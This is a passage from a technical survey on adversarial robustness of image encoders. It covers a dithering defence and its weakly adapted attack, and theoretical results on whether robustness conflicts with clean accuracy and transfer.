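TeCoA can't be applied to DINO, which has no text encoder, but FARE can, because it needs only the original image features. Before strong public encoders were available, the main way to train a robust encoder without labels was *adversarial contrastive learning*, in which an attack perturbs one of two altered copies of an image to push their features apart. The encoder has to learn useful features and robustness at the same time, usually from far fewer images, while FARE starts with useful features and aims to preserve them.

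The similarity tests provide little evidence about the tasks for which many developers choose self-supervised encoders, such as segmentation and depth estimation. On those tasks, the 2024 benchmark found a substantial drop in performance on clean images. *Dithering Defense* instead alters each image before it reaches the encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged.

*Dithering* is a printing technique for reproducing a picture with few colours. With three levels per colour channel, every value becomes 0, 128 or 255. If a value of 90 becomes 128, it is 38 too high, and the program subtracts shares of that error from neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. This keeps the average colour of each small area close to the original. In the main version of the defence, a blur then smooths away the dots. The rounding is meant to destroy the attacker's precise pattern.

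The table shows results for a small DINOv2 encoder at 3/255, with three levels and a blur. SIA is an attack designed to keep working when the image is changed, and the adapted attack is a version of SIA partly tailored to the defence. Classification, segmentation and retrieval scores are percentages. Depth is measured by error, so lower is better.

| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, PGD | Defence, clean | Defence, SIA | Defence, adapted SIA |
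|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 94.89 | 0.00 | 90.83 | 79.55 | 77.33 |
| Segmentation | 79.26 | 10.50 | 72.12 | 64.58 | 63.15 |
| Depth error | 0.55 | 6.41 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Image retrieval | 84.46 | 0.46 | 77.14 | 71.66 | 70.83 |

Without a defence, one fragile encoder makes all four tasks fail under attack. With the defence, clean performance drops moderately, and most of what remains appears to survive the attack. If these figures were confirmed, they would be much better than anything adversarial fine-tuning has achieved with CLIP at a similar budget.

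The researchers tested an adapted attack, but it was probably too weak. It rounds the image to a chosen number of levels during some or all of its steps and treats the rounding as if it had no effect on the gradient. As described, it doesn't include the blur, although an attacker could easily include it because a blur is a fixed weighted average with an exact gradient. The results for blur alone also suggest this omission. The adapted attack lowered classification accuracy only from 69.72% to 67.37%, whereas an attack that accounted for the blur would be expected to defeat that defence almost entirely. At one setting, the adapted attack left even the undefended encoder with 91.61% accuracy.

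Dithering preserves the average colour of small areas, and the blur computes such averages, so a smooth perturbation spread over many pixels should pass through both. An attacker who optimised a perturbation through the exact blur would tend to find one like this. Until someone runs that attack, 77.33% is only an upper bound on the defence's robust classification accuracy, and the true figure could be close to zero.

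## Do robustness and transferability conflict in principle?

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy on new datasets in every comparison above. The loss could come from today's training methods, or it could be unavoidable. Xu and colleagues' toy example showed that good transfer doesn't require robustness, but left open whether robustness hinders transfer. Most of the theory concerns a single task. In that setting, researchers can prove that clean and robust accuracy conflict for some kinds of data and rule out a conflict for others. Encoders pose a further difficulty because their developers don't know which patterns later tasks will need.

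### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct an artificial task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, which lean very slightly towards it:

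$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

With $p=0.95$, $d=400$ and $\eta=0.1$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 400 has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

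Now let an $\ell_\infty$ attacker change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$. Subtracting $0.2y$ from each weak feature moves the average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and its accuracy falls to 2.3%. The attacker can lower a strong feature of 1 only to 0.8, which still has the right sign. The table also includes the classifier that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs. It combines the sign of the strong feature with the weak average and relies mostly on the average.

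| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.2 | 9.8 |

A cleverer classifier can't escape the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

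The proof relies on two groups of inputs that look identical. The attacker can make an input's weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. If the input's strong feature is correct, it still points to the input's own class, while the weak features now point to the other. Clean inputs from the other class look the same when their strong feature is wrong, so a classifier can be right about these attacked inputs only as often as it is wrong about those clean ones. The clean inputs in this group make up 5% of the data. A classifier with a 1% error rate on all clean data can therefore misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it classifies at most a fifth of the attacked inputs correctly, or 19% of all the data. Making its errors on other clean inputs would raise its robust accuracy less. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%, and at 95%, a classifier that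 uses only the strong feature reaches the limit.

This conflict comes from the data distribution itself, so more training data can't remove it. On real datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many. This is consistent with Utrera and colleagues' finding that robust encoders helped most on small target datasets.

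Which features count as robust also depends on the attacker's norm. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget just above 1 can reverse the strong feature's sign every time by perturbing only that feature. If the attacker instead spreads the same budget over the 400 weak features, their average falls by only 0.05, which leaves 84% accuracy. An encoder that keeps only features robust to one kind of attack may therefore discard features robust to another.

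### The same features on a new task

The following extension to transfer is an invented illustration and does not come from Tsipras and colleagues' paper. Suppose three encoders are each used for two target tasks, against the same attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. In one task, only the strong feature predicts the label, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time. In the other, only the weak features predict the label. Each cell gives the clean and robust accuracy of a suitable head, in percent.

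| The encoder outputs | Label in the strong feature | Label in the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0 / 95.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Weak average only | 50.0 / 50.0 | 97.7 / 2.3 |
| Both | 95.0 / 95.0 | 97.7 / 2.3 |

A robust encoder that outputs only the strong feature loses nothing on the first task. On the second task, it discards all the useful information, so its head does no better than chance. The other encoders reach 97.7% clean accuracy on the second task but have almost no robustness, and no better encoder or head could increase it without lowering clean accuracy. Because the attacker can make either class look exactly like the other, a classifier with clean accuracy $a$ has robust accuracy of at most $1-a$. The conflict in this column comes from the task and the attack budget. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the weak average would have 84% accuracy under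 attack.

The encoder that outputs both features matches the best clean accuracy on both tasks and the best robust accuracy on the first. It is not robust if every feature must be stable, since an attacker can move its second output by four standard deviations. But on the first task the head can give that output a weight of zero, and the resulting classifier is exactly as robust as one built on the strong feature alone. A developer who requires every feature to be stable therefore gives up tasks that they could keep by requiring stability only of the final classifier.

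FARE trains every feature to be stable, yet on average it preserved more of CLIP's broad performance than TeCoA did, because it also keeps the features close to those of the original encoder.

If the choice is left to the head and both kinds of feature predict the target label, the engineer has to train the head adversarially, because ordinary training will favour the weak features, as in the third row of the first table. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, prove that adversarial training can be limited to the head in some multi-index models, where the label depends on the input only through a few directions. If the coordinates along these directions are statistically independent of the rest, ordinary training can learn the features, and robust tuning of a linear layer on top is enough. The number of extra examples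 needed for robustness does not grow with the number of input dimensions.

In Hua and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, heads trained adversarially on frozen standard encoders stayed below 2% robust accuracy. The independence assumption may explain the difference. The invented example also has separate outputs for the strong and weak features, so a head can ignore one of them. A standard image encoder may mix stable and fragile patterns in all its features, which would leave a linear head no stable direction to use.

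### How far apart a head can push similar images

A general limit applies to any encoder and head. Suppose no perturbation within the budget moves the features $f(x)$ by more than $\tau$. A head $g$ is *$L$-Lipschitz* if its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance its input moves. For two images $x$ and $x'$ within the budget of each other,

$$|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))|\le L\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\tau .$$

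With $\tau=0.1$ and $L=5$, the two scores can differ by at most 0.5. For the head to score one image at least 1 and the other at most −1, $L$ must be at least 20. Nern and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the loss of a linear head. Their result also covers regression tasks, where the output is a number instead of a class.

The limit alone does not rule out high clean accuracy, because a steep enough head can separate any two feature vectors that are not identical, however close they are. In practice, scarce training data, noise and penalties on large weights make very steep heads unreliable.

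A steeper head can't restore robust accuracy, however, when two images with different labels are $2\varepsilon$ apart or closer. The image halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so an attacker can turn either one into it, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them.

Salman and colleagues' single-pixel task is an example. Every image is black except perhaps for one pixel, whose value is $\delta$ in one class and 0 in the other. A standard encoder should separate the classes perfectly however small $\delta$ is. Salman and colleagues expect an encoder trained to ignore changes of size $\varepsilon$ to transfer less well if $\delta<\varepsilon$. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, even a change from black to full brightness, which has size 1, falls within the budget. At a budget of 0.01, a difference of six colour levels out of 255 is enough to keep the perturbation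 balls around the two images from overlapping. This fits their finding that small budgets worked best for most datasets with sharp images.

The argument describes a tendency but doesn't prove that a robust encoder must lose the pixel's value. Adversarial training penalises errors only on the source task, so the encoder may keep that value in a feature that the source head ignores. Engstrom and colleagues found that robust features preserved objects and patterns from outside the source classes.

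Real fine-grained tasks also rarely depend on one pixel, so they aren't automatically fragile. Suppose two bird species differ by a pale bar on the wing that covers 500 pixels, or 1,500 colour values, and changes each value by 0.2. The $\ell_2$ distance between the two versions of the image is $0.2\sqrt{1500}\approx7.7$, more than twice the budget of 3, so a classifier could in principle recognise the bar under attack. If the mark covers only 100 pixels, the distance is about 3.5, which is less than twice the budget, and robust recognition from that mark alone is impossible. Against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the size of the mark wouldn't matter, and its contrast of 51 levels would be more than enough.

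### Equal budgets with unequal meaning

A perturbation budget limits the size of a change to an image, regardless of how the change affects the image's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two altered ImageNet photographs whose perturbations have the same $\ell_2$ size, though one is invisible and the other changes what the picture shows. A classifier that ignores every perturbation of that size will miss the change in content, and one that detects this change may also react to the invisible perturbation.

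The paper cites a similar $\ell_\infty$ case, in which a perturbation of 16/255 made an image of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class. A random perturbation of the same size has no such effect. The usual test budget of 4/255 is a quarter as large, so this case does not show that current robust encoders are insensitive to changes of class. The paper does suggest that some CIFAR-10 defences may already be too insensitive.

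For an encoder, the harm depends on tasks that its developers may never see. A change that doesn't matter for telling dogs from cats may matter for telling two breeds of dog apart. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to one curve fitted to the results, the perturbation needed to fool a network shrinks by about half when accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The paper suggests that greater sensitivity to the differences between dog breeds could increase both accuracy and vulnerability. But the networks differed in architecture, so this correlation does not show that finer distinctions caused the vulnerability.

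### The distance between classes in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They call a dataset *$r$-separated* if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. To test their claim, they searched each of four datasets for the closest pair of differently labelled images. The table gives $\ell_\infty$ distances, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

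| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of SVHN's 73,257. Each remaining distance is at least three times the budget, and separation requires only twice the budget.

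Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust classifier exists for any $r$-separated distribution. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a perturbation of size $r$, it is still at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so no other class is closer. On CIFAR-10, where the closest images from different classes differ by about 54 colour levels, an attack of 8 levels leaves an image at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from any other.

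Yang and colleagues point out that Tsipras and colleagues' artificial classes are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions of the weak features have overlapping tails. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

The measurements don't justify a conclusion that strong. In a sample of 10,000 examples from the artificial distribution with 400 weak features, the closest pair with different labels would probably be about 2.9 apart, more than 14 times the budget of 0.2. This sample would look safely separated by the test in the table, even though the theorem proves that the trade-off is unavoidable. The separation would be large because the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and in high dimensions two random examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one.

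Photographs have the same property to some degree. Two different photographs usually differ strongly at some pixel, even when both show the same kind of object. If all the images in a collection are far apart, the collection is separated under any labelling, even a random one, from which a classifier could learn nothing that applies to new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises a related objection. Separation means only that no image from another class lies close to $x$, so the paper also measures how far apart images of the same class are. If an image's nearest neighbours often belong to other classes, a classifier based on distance will make many mistakes however well separated the classes are.

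Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theorem concerns all the images a distribution could produce, but their measurements cover only finite samples. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. They also built demonstration networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. The proof assumes a classifier defined using the full set of possible images in each class, so it gives little guidance on how to learn such a classifier from examples.

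The four datasets also omit fine-grained tasks, which matter most for transfer, and Restricted ImageNet merges similar classes, such as the dog breeds, into nine broad groups. Repeating the measurement on Birdsnap or Aircraft would probably not resolve this, because photographs of two bird species usually differ in background and pose, which would put them far apart regardless of species. A more informative test would alter only the distinguishing mark in a photograph and measure the size of that change.

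Human vision is perhaps better evidence that there is no conflict for everyday objects. People easily recognise a dog in an image altered by 4/255, so the visible patterns must be enough to identify it. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks also use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a robust network could match human accuracy and still be less accurate than a standard one.

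### How much accuracy training leaves unused

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the practical trade-off. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and 83.51% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, those figures fell to about 93% and 43.51%. The network therefore fit the training images robustly, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new images from the same dataset.

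Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this gap. With one setting of TRADES on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy with TRADES rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, but clean accuracy was still about 9 percentage points lower than with standard training. Better training can therefore narrow the trade-off, but these results don't establish whether it can eliminate the trade-off.

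### Robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for the gap between training and test images. In its model, the two classes are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The centres have length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise in each coordinate can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

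A hypothetical case shows why robustness takes more data. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The learner reverses the sign of its negative-class examples, averages all its examples, and uses the result $\hat w$ as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new image from the positive class, the score $\hat w\cdot x$ averages 10,000. With a single training example, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the classifier labels over 99% of clean images correctly.

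An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, most of each weight is noise, and the sum is about 48,500. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ then lowers the score by about 12,100, enough to misclassify most images. With 16 examples, the noise in the weights partly averages out, the sum falls to about 14,500, and the same $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by only about 3,600. The noise does little harm on clean images because its effects largely cancel, but the attacker can choose the sign of each pixel's change so that they all add up.

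For this model, Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, while the number $n$ needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\le c' ,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. With fewer examples, the learner remains so unsure where the centres lie that one fixed perturbation per class can make the classes indistinguishable to it. The growth with $\sqrt d$ suggests why larger images may be harder. This value is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The constants are unknown, so nobody can turn these figures into a required number of photographs.

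The amount of extra data that robustness requires also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second data model, every coordinate is either 1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1, so a single training example is enough for robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Adding a rounding layer of this kind greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy stopped rising with more training data well before robust accuracy did.

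Round Gaussian clouds lack the shapes, textures and repeated objects of natural images. The lower limit also assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge of where the centres are. A pretrained encoder is meant to supply such knowledge, so Schmidt and colleagues' result partly supports transfer. A developer with 67 aircraft photographs per class can't learn robust features from scratch, but might reuse features learned from a source task with a million images.

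### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, analyse this kind of borrowing. Their procedure has two stages. The developer first trains one encoder adversarially on $t$ source tasks with $n$ examples each, using a separate head for every task. The developer then freezes the encoder and trains a new head adversarially on $m$ target examples. For common types of loss, the amount by which the target's robust loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most of order

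$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(F)}{n}+\frac{d\,C(H)}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(F)}{m}} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in an image, $k$ the number of features, and $C(H)$ and $C(F)$ measure the complexity of the available encoders and heads. Learning the encoder takes the most examples, and all $nt$ source examples contribute to it. The target examples are needed only to learn a simple head on $k$ features. A ResNet-50 encoder outputs 2,048 features, while a 224-by-224 image has about 73 times as many colour values. If every task has a classifier with zero robust loss, the excess loss falls in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

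Deng and colleagues had proved a similar result for linear encoders, where adversarial training helps when the source tasks are diverse and differ in difficulty. Watkins and colleagues extend the analysis to much more general encoders, but the assumptions are still strong:

- All the tasks use images from the same distribution and differ only in their labels.
- One shared set of features suits every task.
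- An encoder that does nearly as well as possible under attack on the source tasks must also do nearly as well as possible under attack on the target. Watkins and colleagues call this robust task diversity.
- The target head has adversarial training as well, so the theorem does not cover ordinary adaptation.

Training an encoder on ImageNet and then using it for medical scans violates the first assumption. The third assumption is hard to check for a target task that doesn't exist yet.

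The bound also covers only the distance from an ideal predictor, which may itself do badly under attack. In the invented task whose label can be predicted only from the weak features, no classifier exceeds 50% robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.2. An encoder that discards those features therefore does no worse than the ideal predictor under attack, but clean accuracy falls from 97.7% to 50%. So a guarantee of robust transfer can hold even when clean transfer fails completely.

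### Robust adaptation from clean examples

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Soichiro Kumano, October 2026) removes the need for adversarial training on the target task. It studies *in-context learning*, in which a transformer receives labelled examples as part of its input and classifies a new input without changing its weights. The attacker alters only the new input.

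Each task consists of two Gaussian classes. The average position $\mu$ of a class and the variances $\Sigma$ around it are the same in every task, but each task rotates them in a new random direction. The classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy uses, before the rotation, the weights

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where $\tau$ now stands for a penalty that is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget. In an invented case with two directions, let $\mu=(2,\,0.3)$, and let the variances be 1 and 0.01. The second direction is faint but very consistent.

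| Penalty $\tau$ | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, budget 1.04 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 30) | 99.98 | 0.0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.30) | 98.2 | 84.1 |

Kumano proves that a linear transformer, which omits the usual softmax step, can learn to apply the right weights in every rotated task. After adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each, its robust error on an unseen task exceeds the lowest possible value by order $1/\sqrt T+1/N$. This result requires enough layers to handle the number of different variances and a budget smaller than the length of $\mu$. A standard pretrained network stays a fixed distance from the optimum when the useful directions have different variances, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

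The proof doesn't remove the trade-off. Even with unlimited data, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy, as in the table. Robust prediction also needs more examples in the input. When one example is enough to come within a given distance of the best clean accuracy, the number needed to come equally close to the best robust accuracy grows with $\sqrt d$, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

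Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual softmax step to tell apart pairs of image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0% and robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on such pairs, so the robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is barely better than guessing.

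The theory covers only some unseen tasks. Because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ never change, every new task has the same mixture of strong and faint signals as the pretraining tasks, only in different directions. The proof therefore does not cover tasks whose labels depend entirely on a faint signal, on which robust encoders seem most likely to fail. It also does not cover stable patterns that mislead in a new setting, such as the backgrounds in Moayeri and colleagues' model.
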